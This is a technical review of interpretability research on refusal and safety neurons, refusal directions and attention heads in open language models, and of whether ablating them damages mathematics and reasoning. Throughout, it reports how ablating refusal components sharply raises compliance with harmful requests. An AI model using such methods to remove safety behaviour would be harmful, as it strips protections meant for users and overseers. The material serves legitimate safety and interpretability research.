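Refusal and arithmetic use the same types of component in a similar order. In both, attention heads gather information from the prompt, and later layers turn it into an output. For refusal, Chu and colleagues found harm-detecting heads in the early and middle layers, followed by safety neurons, with refusal heads nearer the output. For short sums, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer.

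The arithmetic and refusal circuits overlap in layers in the two small model families where a comparison is possible. The arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B lie in layers 16 to 32. Nguyen and colleagues studied refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture, and found that the component with the largest effect could be a head in layer 30 or the MLP in layer 31, depending on how they had trained the model. In Gemma-2-9B, they found the largest effects on refusal in layers 37 to 41 after supervised fine-tuning. Those layers are within the range where Qu and Gomes place the final calculation, and well after the planning heads in layers 12 to 27.

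Two tasks using the same layer is weak evidence that they share components, since the last layers help produce every kind of reply. In layer 19 of GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream by their effect on each task, then compared the top 400 across tasks. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50% of their top 400. Sums and questions that only required finding a number in the text shared 22% to 23%. Sums and factual questions shared 9% to 10%, about the 9.8% expected by chance, even though layer 19 was the most important late MLP for both. The comparison ignores how large each effect was, but it shows that separate tasks can use different parts of one layer.

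None of these studies of arithmetic or code included a refusal task, and the refusal studies by Chu, Nguyen, Prakash and their colleagues didn't map arithmetic or coding circuits in the same models. None of this work therefore measures how much the components for refusal overlap with those for arithmetic or code. The closest evidence is indirect. Arithmetic problems produce little refusal signal, and some refusal features have labels related to programming.

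The ranking that Stolfo and colleagues used would be a simple way to measure the overlap between arithmetic and refusal neurons. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP, so the top 200 for addition and the top 200 for refusal in one layer would share about 200 × 200 / 14,336 ≈ 3 neurons by chance. An overlap of 50 would be strong evidence that the two circuits share neurons, but an overlap of three would not rule out an effect on arithmetic, because a refusal neuron can change the input to arithmetic neurons in later layers. Researchers would still have to ablate the refusal neurons and test the model on sums.

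Timing could help separate refusal from arithmetic, because a model usually commits to refusing at the start of its reply but calculates throughout its solution to a word problem. Researchers could ablate refusal components only while the model processes the prompt and begins its reply, then compare the GSM8K score with the score when the ablation continues to the end of the reply. If accuracy fell only under the longer ablation, the components would probably be contributing to the calculation.

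## Two neuron studies that disagree about mathematics

Two studies of small models compared the neurons behind safety with those behind reasoning, and they seem to contradict each other. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) found that training a model to be safe and training it to reason mostly change different neurons. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) found that switching off safety neurons makes a model much worse at mathematics. Both findings can be true, because a neuron can be essential for mathematics without changing much when a model trains on reasoning.

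### Neurons that safety training changes

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on about 110,000 chat conversations each. They then gave each model safety training on about 42,500 pairs of replies, teaching it to prefer the less harmful reply.

The training multiplied the activation of each MLP neuron by a learned factor and left all other weights unchanged. Each neuron still reads the same pattern from the residual stream and writes the same vector back, so it is easier to compare before and after training. But the study is less informative about capabilities that training removes, because full training can rewrite the weights behind a skill, not just rescale neuron activations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how full training would affect their results.

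They ranked the neurons by how far safety training had moved their activations:

change score = √(mean of (activation after − activation before)²)

The mean covers about 40,000 tokens from replies to 200 prompts. Both versions of the model processed the same text, which the version without safety training generated. If a neuron's activations on three tokens were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 before safety training and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 after it, the squared differences are 0, 0.16 and 0.09. Their mean is 0.083, and the change score is the square root of that, about 0.29.

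A high score shows that safety training changed a neuron's activity, but not that the neuron makes replies safer. The score also favours neurons with large activations. Raising an activation of 5 by 2% changes it by 0.1, the same amount as raising an activation of 0.2 by 50%.

Few neurons changed much. In Llama-2-7B, which has about 350,000 MLP neurons, only 876 had a score above 0.1. In all three models, the neuron ranked 20,000th had a score of around 0.035.

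### Dynamic activation patching

To find out whether these neurons affect safety, Chen and colleagues adapted activation patching. The usual method compares two prompts in one model and measures the effect on the next token. Their version, dynamic activation patching, compares two models on one prompt and continues for the whole reply:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the prompt and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
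2. Run the earlier model on the same prompt, but overwrite those neurons' activations with the stored ones.
3. Add the token that the earlier model predicts to the end of the text.
4. Repeat both runs on the longer text until the reply is complete.

The repetition matters because a reply can open with an apology and still help. A separate model then gave each reply a harm score, with lower scores for safer replies.

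Overwriting enough neurons would make any model behave like the safety-trained one, so it matters how few are needed. Chen and colleagues used the top 20,000, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. With these patched, the fine-tuned models recovered over 90% of the safety-trained models' score on BeaverTails, the main safety test.

That figure seems to compare final scores, which overstates the patch's effect on Gemma. Gemma's patched score of −12.6 is 93% of the safety-trained model's −13.6, but it scored −8.2 before patching. The patch therefore closed 4.4 points of a 5.4-point gap, or 81%. The table shows the same calculation for all the models and safety tests.

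| Model | BeaverTails (% of gap closed) | RedTeam (%) | HarmBench (%) | JailbreakLLMs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 102 | 104 | 81 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 87 | 82 | 74 |
| Gemma-7B | 81 | 67 | 71 | 77 |

These neurons account for most, but not all, of the effect of safety training. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

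For comparison, they patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as in the safety group, and this had no effect on safety. But they didn't match the random neurons for activation size or for how much training had changed them. Most neurons barely changed, so patching a random one usually replaces its activation with nearly the same number. The control shows that the effect of safety training lies in the neurons that changed most, but not that those neurons specialise in safety.

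Some safety neurons probably have other functions. Chen and colleagues found that the top safety neurons in Llama-2-7B promote words for food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but no tokens related to safety. Similarly, Prakash and colleagues found that many refusal features have labels related to programming and punctuation.

### Overlap with helpfulness and reasoning

Chen and colleagues then repeated the ranking after training the models on other kinds of preferences. They used seven datasets in all: two for safety, two for helpfulness, two for reasoning and one for extracting information from text. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the neurons are in the same order in both rankings and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

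In Llama and Mistral, the safety and helpfulness rankings were very similar, while both correlated much less with the reasoning rankings. The researchers later revised the paper and retitled it *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025). Papernotes' summary of that version puts the correlation between safety and helpfulness above 0.95.

The low correlation with reasoning is weaker evidence of separate circuits than it looks, because one reasoning dataset had only 984 pairs of answers, compared with more than 42,000 in each of the main safety and helpfulness sets. The researchers attribute an odd result in Gemma to too little training on a safety dataset of just 740 pairs, and the small reasoning set could have had the same problem. Dataset size can't explain the whole result, though, since the 740-pair set produced no such anomaly in Llama and the second reasoning set had about 18,700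 pairs.

Similar prompts may also have raised the correlation between safety and helpfulness. The main datasets for both came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, while the larger reasoning set came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A neuron that responds to conversational text could rank highly for both without being important to either.

About 15,000 of the top 20,000 neurons for safety were also in the top 20,000 for helpfulness. In Llama-2-7B, two random sets of that size would share about 1,140 neurons (20,000² / 352,256). Chen and colleagues don't give this count for safety and reasoning, and we can't work it out from a rank correlation, because two lists can rank most neurons differently and still share many near the top.

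#### Exchanging the shared neurons

The researchers used dynamic activation patching to swap the shared neurons' activations between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper. A higher harm cost means the replies are less safe.

| Model | Activations copied | Change in harm cost | Change in helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
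| Llama-2-7B | Helpful model into safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Safe model into helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful model into safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe model into helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful model into safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Safe model into helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every case, one quality improved and the other got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness use the same neurons but need different activations from them. According to Papernotes, the revised paper reports smaller changes for Llama-2-7B (7.3 in harm cost and 7.97 in helpfulness when copying from the helpful model), but the pattern is the same.

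They present this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", by which they mean a loss of helpfulness, not the safety tax on reasoning. They measured both helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails. Refusing a harmful request is safe but unhelpful, and complying is the reverse, so the exchange could produce these results just by changing how often the model refuses, without affecting any skill.

A similar exchange between a safety-trained model and a reasoning-trained one, tested on GSM8K, would give better evidence about mathematics. The 2024 paper has no arithmetic test. It measures general ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rose by at most 0.1 when the researchers patched the fine-tuned models. The revised paper claims that patching has no influence on general ability. Both results concern adding safety activations to a less safe model, which may have different side effects from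 switching safety neurons off.

### Switching off safety neurons

Yan and colleagues began with models that become less safe when trained on mathematics, which is the opposite problem to the safety tax. They fine-tuned several chat models on GSM8K and measured how often the models gave harmful replies to harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

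As a control, they kept the GSM8K stories but replaced each question with one the model could answer by copying words from the story, such as what someone sold instead of how many.

| Model | Change in harmful replies after GSM8K training (points) | Change after copying-only training (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 |
| Phi3.5-Mini (4B) | +5.75 | −0.55 |
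| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 |

Training on the stories alone therefore doesn't explain most of the loss of safety, except in Mistral. The worked solutions in GSM8K are longer than the copied answers, so answer length could explain some of the difference. Yan and colleagues suspected that mathematics and safety compete for the same neurons, and tested this by switching safety neurons off.

#### How they chose the neurons

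The researchers made a second version of each harmful request by adding a sentence that stated a malicious purpose. This made the models more likely to refuse. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the share of harmful replies fell from 22.94% to 5%. The researchers recorded the MLP activations across each request and its reply, took each neuron's highest activation on any token, and compared the two versions. They defined safety neurons as those with the largest increases in every pair when the malicious purpose was added.

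The pairs do not cleanly contrast refusal with compliance. Qwen3-4B already avoided giving a harmful reply to about 77% of the original requests, so in most pairs it behaved safely both times, and the main difference was the extra sentence. A longer text also gives each neuron more tokens on which to reach a high value. The method may therefore have picked out neurons that respond to the added sentence as well as neurons that help produce refusals.

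Requiring a large increase in every pair also favours neurons that are strongly active on many kinds of text. These general-purpose neurons are likely to matter for mathematics, regardless of their role in safety.

It is also unclear how selective the ablation was. Yan and colleagues call the units neurons, but in places they describe them as dimensions of the "MLP residual stream". If they mean the numbers an MLP adds to the stream, each number combines contributions from thousands of neurons. Zeroing one of these numbers would be much less selective than zeroing a neuron, as Chen and colleagues use the term.

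#### What happened to mathematics

The researchers set the chosen neurons to zero while the models replied, then did the same with an equal number of random neurons. These are the average changes:

| Neurons set to zero | Harmful replies (points) | Mathematics accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety neurons | +13.26 | −18.19 |
| Random neurons | −2.19 | −7.32 |

The chosen neurons seem to support safe behaviour, because general damage to the model doesn't easily explain the rise in harmful replies. A broken model tends to write nonsense, which a judge would probably rate as harmless, and ablating random neurons made harmful replies slightly less common.

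The mathematics result is harder to interpret because ablating random neurons also caused a loss of 7.32 points, about 40% of the loss from ablating the safety neurons. Much of the damage may therefore have little to do with safety. The remaining 10.87 points could reflect neurons that refusal and mathematics share, but Yan and colleagues matched the random neurons to the safety neurons only in number, not in layer or activation size.

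Layer matters because the MLPs in the second half of a model do much of the computation for short sums. If the safety neurons were mostly in those layers and the random ones were spread throughout the model, ablating the safety neurons would damage arithmetic more even if they had no special connection with it. The researchers controlled for layer in a separate experiment on attention heads in Qwen3-4B, where they drew the random heads from the same layers as the heads under study. Ablating the chosen heads weakened a refusal signal in the activations more than ablating the random ones did, but the researchers don't report an effect on mathematics.

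Activation size matters because zeroing a neuron with an activation of 2 changes it 20 times as much as zeroing one with an activation of 0.1. Since the selection method favours strongly active neurons, ablating the selected neurons probably disturbed the models more than ablating random ones. A large effect is therefore not enough to show what the neurons do, as was also true of the single attention head whose removal eliminated most of a model's GSM8K score.

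The likely cause of a loss also depends on the kind of mathematics tested. Yan and colleagues used MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic word problems, and 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. A large loss on MultiArith would suggest damage to basic arithmetic, reading or answer formatting. On AIME, the same loss could come from small errors that build up over a long solution. Reading the failed solutions, as Qu and Gomes did in their study of planning heads, would help distinguish these explanations.

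### The reciprocal activation shift

Yan and colleagues also wanted to measure how far mathematics training draws on safety neurons. Their measure, the reciprocal activation shift (RAS), combines two changes in a group of neurons. One is how much activations on harmful requests shrink during training, and the other is how much activations on mathematics problems grow:

shrinkage = (1/n) Σ |(before − after) / after × before|

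growth = (1/n) Σ |(after − before) / before × after|

RAS = 2 × shrinkage × growth / (shrinkage + growth)

Here n is the number of neurons in the group. The shrinkage sum includes only neurons whose activation on harmful requests fell, and the growth sum includes only neurons whose activation on mathematics rose.

Suppose a group has only one neuron. If its activation on harmful requests falls from 2 to 1, the shrinkage is (2 − 1) / 1 × 2 = 2. If its activation on mathematics rises from 1 to 1.5, the growth is (1.5 − 1) / 1 × 1.5 = 0.75. The RAS is the harmonic mean of the shrinkage and the growth, which stays low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 2 × 0.75 / 2.75 ≈ 1.09.

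In a larger group, a high RAS doesn't mean that any one neuron serves both purposes. RAS averages shrinkage and growth separately, so half the neurons could become less active on harmful requests while the other half became more active on mathematics. Yan and colleagues describe their result as entanglement within individual neurons, but the formula can't establish that.

RAS also depends on the size of the activations, so doubling every activation in a group doubles the group's RAS. The researchers found a higher RAS in safety neurons than in random ones and took this as a sign of entanglement, but the safety neurons might simply have had larger activations. A neuron whose activation falls close to zero can also outweigh many others in the sum for shrinkage. For example, a neuron whose activation falls from 1 to 0.01 contributes 99 to that sum.

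#### Does it track the loss of safety?

The researchers saved eight versions of a model during GSM8K training and compared the RAS with the change in harmful replies. In Qwen3-4B the correlation was 0.89 (p = 0.003). The table gives the results for all four small models, along with the correlations for random neurons and for the growth term alone.

| Model | RAS, safety neurons | RAS, random neurons | Growth on mathematics alone |
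| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.89 | −0.67 | 0.76 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The RAS of safety neurons has the highest average, but much of its advantage comes from Qwen3-4B and Phi3.5-Mini. In OLMo2-1B, random neurons did almost as well. In OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, the growth term alone did better than the full measure, so information about safety activations added nothing in those two models.

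With eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. By that standard, the result is clear in Qwen3-4B, borderline in OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and absent in Phi3.5-Mini. That threshold is too low, because successive versions from one training run aren't independent. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

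A comparison between two kinds of worked solutions is more convincing. The researchers had a language model edit GSM8K solutions to add shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, without changing the final answers. A control set had such shortcuts removed. In all four small models, the RAS was higher after training on the solutions with shortcuts than after training on the control set. Because this compares two trained versions of the same model, it is less vulnerable to differences in activation size between groups of neurons.

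Harmful replies followed the same pattern in three of the models. In Qwen3-4B, they rose by 22.17 points after training on the shortcuts and fell by 5.69 points after training on the control solutions. In OLMo2-1B, the exception, they rose by 0.29 points with shortcuts and 1.00 point with the control, even though its RAS was higher with shortcuts.

### Why the results differ

The two studies asked different questions, used different interventions and meant different things by "reasoning".

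| | Chen and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How they found safety neurons | Compared a model before and after safety training | Compared two versions of a request in one model |
| How they linked safety with reasoning | Correlated rankings of neurons | Zeroed safety neurons and tested mathematics |
| What "reasoning" means | Pairs of better and worse answers used for training | Mathematics problems that the model solves |
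| Random neurons | Matched for layer, but not for activation size | Matched for neither |
| Result | Safety and reasoning rankings differ | Mathematics gets worse |

Suppose a model learns during pre-training to use a neuron that helps carry numbers through a calculation, and the neuron's activation on arithmetic problems is 3 both before and after further training on reasoning. Its change score is 0, so it comes last in the reasoning ranking of Chen and colleagues, even though zeroing it could ruin the calculation. A list of neurons that change during reasoning training may therefore leave out many of the neurons that do the reasoning.

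The interventions also differ in size. Most of the 20,000 safety neurons in Llama-2-7B had change scores between about 0.035 and 0.1, so dynamic activation patching usually changes their activations only slightly. If safety training lowers a neuron's activation from 2 to 1.9, undoing that change raises it by 0.1, while zeroing the neuron lowers it by 1.9.

This suggests running dynamic activation patching in reverse on a model that lost mathematical ability during safety training. Researchers could copy activations from the model before safety training into the safety-trained model and see whether its GSM8K score recovers. Zeroing the same neurons could lower the score even if safety training caused the original loss by changing them, because zeroing also removes whatever else those neurons do.

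It is also unclear what "reasoning" means here. Preference training teaches a model which of two answers people or graders consider better, and this can change its style as well as its ability to find the correct answer. Chen and colleagues don't report whether their reasoning-trained models became better at mathematics. If the models didn't improve, the reasoning ranking is weak evidence about which neurons mathematics depends on.

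Other neuron studies offer only indirect evidence about shared neurons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025) protects a model's safety during later fine-tuning by separating its safety neurons from what the paper calls foundation neurons. This would be unnecessary if the two groups never overlapped. *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Wang, 2025) reports that removing neurons related to reasoning made harmful replies much rarer, while removing random neurons had no effect. Wang concludes that later training had masked the models' safety mechanisms without erasing them. If refusal relied heavily on the reasoning neurons, removing them should have made harmful replies more common. However, a model that can no longer reason may also be less able to write a harmful answer.

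### Neither study restored mathematics

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues found that removing safety neurons improved mathematics. Chen and colleagues added safety activations to models and didn't test removal. Yan and colleagues removed safety neurons, but accuracy fell. They also didn't compare mathematics scores before and after safety training, so there was no known loss for the ablation to reverse.

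*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that ablating refusal-related neurons left average MMLU accuracy within one point of its original level across eight chat models. This is some evidence against broad damage, but MMLU is a weak test of arithmetic because most of its questions test general knowledge. If 60 of 1,000 questions required calculation and accuracy on those fell by 15 points, the overall score would drop by only 0.9 points.

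## Removing the refusal direction from reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies, so its refusal may depend on the prompt, the chain of thought, or both. The model also works through mathematics problems in its chain of thought, so an intervention that removes refusal there could easily disrupt the mathematics too.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this on four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. Three are small models that learned to reason by distillation, in which a small model imitates the output of a larger one: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, is larger. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and taught it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought.

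### Refusal in the prompt and in the thinking

The researchers collected 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain. An automated judge scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If refusal were determined before the chain of thought began, replies that followed one chain should vary as much as replies to the same prompt across all its chains.

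| Model | Average standard deviation, all replies to a prompt | Average standard deviation, replies after one chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The averages overstate how much the chain of thought matters, because a standard deviation over five replies tends to be smaller than one over 25. If every reply had an independent 4% chance of complying, the average standard deviation over five replies would be about half that over 25, even though the chain of thought made no difference.

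Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one prompt, the DeepSeek Llama model wrote five chains of thought, and the researchers sampled ten replies after each. All ten replies scored 0 for three of the chains and 1 for the other two. The researchers had looked for prompts like this, but the scores would almost never divide so neatly if the replies didn't depend on the chain of thought.

They then took 32 such prompts for each of two models and regenerated the text from successive points in the thinking. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 replies each. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the DeepSeek Qwen model, which learned from the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

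A completed chain of thought can also make a refusal harder to change. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that the DeepSeek Llama model's chain of thought reinforces refusal, so steering works less well when it stays fixed.

### Two refusal directions

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed each refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation when it complied from its average activation when it refused. All their prompts were harmful or borderline, whereas Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The direction should therefore depend more on whether the model refused and less on whether the request was harmful. The refused requests were probably still more harmful on average, because models are more likely to comply with borderline ones.

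One version of the refusal direction uses activations on the tokens between the user's message and the start of the chain of thought, while the other averages activations over the whole chain. The two versions generally had quite low cosine similarity, which the researchers take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal.

Low similarity isn't strong evidence for separate mechanisms, because the two versions of the refusal direction are computed from different activations. Activations at the end of the prompt can reflect only the request and what the model is about to do, while those during the thinking also reflect the words it is writing. One version also sorts its examples by prompt, and the other by individual chain of thought.

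Both directions affect refusal. On 487 held-out prompts, the models refused between 30% and 93% of the time before ablation, and at most 10% after ablation of either direction. The effect was weaker on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, where the average compliance score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and direction.

There is some evidence that different directions also have different side effects. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* found three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model: harmfulness, refusal, and whether the prompt and the thinking fit together. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly, but strong steering damaged the model's capabilities. The refusal direction separated the activations best, but steering along it was unreliable. At least in that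 model, a direction that mixes refusal with harmfulness could therefore cause damage that has little to do with refusal.

### Scores on mathematics and reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each model before and after ablating the chain-of-thought direction, using AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and BBEH Mini (460 difficult reasoning puzzles). In their chart of the scores, which has error bars of one standard error, the ablated model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of its original score. By contrast, most GSM8K scores for ordinary chat models barely changed. The researchers suggest that refusal and general ability are partially entangled in reasoning models.

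A decline of 5% to 30% can be hard to distinguish from noise on tests this small. If a model solves half the AIME problems, a 30% decline is 15 points, or four or five problems, and the standard error of the score is about 9 points. The table shows the size of such declines in standard errors of the difference, using starting scores assumed for illustration.

| Test | Assumed starting score | 5% decline | 30% decline |
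| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 50% | 0.2 standard errors | 1.2 standard errors |
| GPQA Diamond | 50% | 0.5 standard errors | 3.1 standard errors |
| BBEH Mini | 10% | 0.3 standard errors | 1.6 standard errors |

Only the large decline on GPQA would clearly exceed the noise. Even when two scores' error bars don't overlap, the gap may be noise, because the difference between two scores is less certain than either score. A gap must be about 2.8 times the standard error of one score to be significant at the 5% level. On AIME, that is eight of the 30 problems.

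The consistency of the results is better evidence. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least ten of twelve would fall about once in 52 tries. However, the three scores from each model come from the same ablation, so they aren't independent. If one ablation usually moved all of a model's scores together, there would effectively be four results instead of twelve, and all four would fall once in 16 tries. Ablation probably did reduce ability in at least some of the models, but the size of the loss in any one is uncertain.

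#### Whether refusal explains the decline

The researchers don't report a control in which they ablated random directions. Such a control would show little, because a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of its length in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A fairer control would ablate a direction computed from two other kinds of chain of thought, chosen so that activations along it are similar in size to those along the direction the researchers removed.

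Even if the decline is real, refusal and capability may not be more entangled in reasoning models than in chat models. AIME solutions are much longer than GSM8K solutions, so they have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose ablation lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.8%. Over an eight-step GSM8K solution, accuracy falls from 99.2% to 98.4%. Over a 300-step AIME solution, it falls from 74% to 55%, a relative decline of 26%. Reasoning models can correct some of their mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller, but the same slight damage could still lower AIME scores noticeably while barely changing GSM8K scores.

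Some solutions may also never reach an answer. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction raised the share of unfinished generations in every model, from a range of 0.3–2.4% to 2.4–4.1%. Most chains of thought stayed coherent, but some became gibberish or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. These figures come from refused prompts, and a long mathematics solution gives the model more tokens in which to fail this way. If the risk of getting stuck were 2% per thousand tokens, 18% of solutions would get stuck within 10,000 tokens. Reporting the share of unfinished solutions on each test would show how much of the decline they caused.

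How the researchers chose the direction could also matter. In their study of chat models, Arditi and colleagues rejected directions whose ablation noticeably changed the start of replies to harmless requests. For the reasoning models, the researchers favoured directions whose ablation reduced refusal and left replies coherent and complete. Ablating such a direction could still slightly impair reasoning.

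### A direction that mixes refusal with other content

The ablated direction might contain more than refusal. A chain of thought that ends in compliance usually works through a task, considering options and ordering steps, while one that ends in refusal is more likely to discuss why the request is a problem. Subtracting one average from the other would then capture the difference between solving a task and commenting on it, as well as between complying and refusing. Ablation would remove both, including the part the model needs to solve mathematics problems.

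Researchers could test this explanation using only harmless prompts. They could compute a direction from chains of thought that solve a task and chains that only discuss it, then ablate it and repeat the three tests. If scores fell by as much as before, refusal would not be needed to explain the loss. They could also repeat the tests with the end-of-prompt direction, which shouldn't reflect the wording of the chain of thought.

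A direction computed from one kind of refusal can also contain a large part of another. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed a direction from harmless requests that Llama-2-7B refused because they sounded dangerous. Ablating it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. After they separated false refusal from true refusal, compliance with harmful requests was only 3.1%, while compliance with harmless requests that sounded dangerous still rose from 14.8% to 65.6%.

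Separating the two had little effect on general ability. Across five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, scores on MMLU and on ARC-C, a test of school science, stayed within 1.1 points of the original models' scores. These results don't show whether the mixed direction would have done more damage. The same study found that adding a standard safety prompt to Llama-2-7B lowered its ARC-C score from 44.9% to 36.6%. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it reverses the drop.

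### What a cosine of 0.2 implies

*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026), a single-author preprint, directly measures the overlap between refusal and capability directions. It reports that the refusal direction in a 2-billion-parameter model had cosines of about +0.18 with a coding direction and −0.22 with a logic direction, and that perplexity on mathematics and code changed little after a correction for such overlap.

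In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so values near 0.2 are well above chance. Their effect under ablation is small, though. Let c be a coding direction of length 1, and let r be a refusal direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2 to c. If a coding signal has strength s, it contributes the vector sc to the residual stream. Ablating r gives

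sc − r(r·sc) = s(c − 0.2r)

The strength that remains along c is

s(1 − 0.2²) = 0.96s

or 96% of the original. The sign of the cosine makes no difference, because the formula squares it. For cosines of +0.18 and −0.22, the remaining strengths are 97% and 95%.

A loss of 4% at one layer is therefore too small by itself to explain a large fall in ability. Repeating the ablation at every layer doesn't necessarily increase the loss. After the first ablation, the signal has no component left along r, so ablating r again removes nothing more. If later layers add more signal along c, each addition loses 4%, and so does the total. The losses don't compound across the layers, which in a 32-layer model would leave only 27% of the signal (0.96^32).

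The loss compounds only if later layers use the weakened signal to compute a new one. Suppose a calculation has eight such stages, each of which writes its result along a different direction with a cosine of 0.2 to r. If each stage's output is proportional to its input, the final result has 0.96⁸ ≈ 72% of its original strength.

Nonlinear steps can amplify a small loss. If a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1, a 4% loss that lowers the input from 1.02 to 0.98 turns it off. A slightly lower logit can also change which token the model writes, and every later step then builds on that token. But most inputs aren't so close to a threshold, and models have some capacity for self-repair. A large loss is therefore possible, but we can't conclude from nonlinearity alone that one happened.

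The 96% figure also leaves out anything else that lies along r. If the residual stream has a total component of 10 along r, ablation lowers its component along c by 0.2 × 10 = 2, even if the coding signal has a strength of only 1. When that shift is the same on every prompt, the information that distinguishes prompts largely survives, but the shift can move activations into a range that later layers rarely meet. Affine ablation, which keeps the usual average along r, would avoid much of this shift.

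Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing only the part of r that overlaps with coding, then only the part that doesn't, and measuring task accuracy each time. If removing the part that doesn't overlap caused most of the accuracy loss, the cosine would be a poor measure of what refusal shares with coding.

#### Why lower perplexity isn't restored ability

Ablation sometimes lowers a model's perplexity on mathematics or code, but this doesn't by itself show that the model has recovered a skill. Researchers usually measure perplexity on a correct solution, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does when solving GSM8K or MBPP problems.

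The gains are also spread over many tokens that have little to do with the skill. If perplexity falls from 9.3 to 9.0, the tokens become about 3% more probable on average, which could come from better predictions of line breaks, common words or the usual layout of a solution. Chat training shifts a model towards a particular style of answer, so any intervention that partly undoes this shift could improve predictions of ordinary text without improving problem-solving.

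Recovering a capability also requires having lost it earlier, and a comparison with the chat model can't show that loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured answers directly, but they had no comparison from before safety training either. The two DeepSeek models have no documented safety training of their own, so there is no known loss from such training to reverse.

### Heads that suppress refusal

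Ablating components in a reasoning model can also increase refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate how likely the model is to refuse, and applied it to each token of the chain of thought. In several reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests, the estimate rose during the thinking, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff.

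The fixed wording that closes the thinking is probably not the only cause of the drop, because models that refused harmful requests more reliably had little or no drop there. It is less clear that the earlier high estimate represents an intention to refuse. The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and replies to ordinary chat, so it could also be detecting harm.

To find the cause, they measured how far each attention head's output at the drop raised or lowered the probe's estimate. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Ablating up to 3% of heads, chosen from those that suppressed refusal, reduced the share of harmful replies to below 10%. Before ablation, the two DeepSeek models gave harmful replies to 31% and 32% of requests on one safety test.

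Garbled replies could account for some of this fall, and the researchers ablated only 3% of heads here because removing more could make the replies collapse. The probe's estimate more than doubled when they ablated 10% of heads, which provides some separate evidence.

Cutting the thinking short also weakened the drop and made refusals more common. Thinking probably strengthens whichever outcome it has moved towards, which would explain why the chain of thought instead reinforced refusal in the DeepSeek Llama model. That finding concerned cases where the model had already refused, while Yin and colleagues studied models that often ended up complying.

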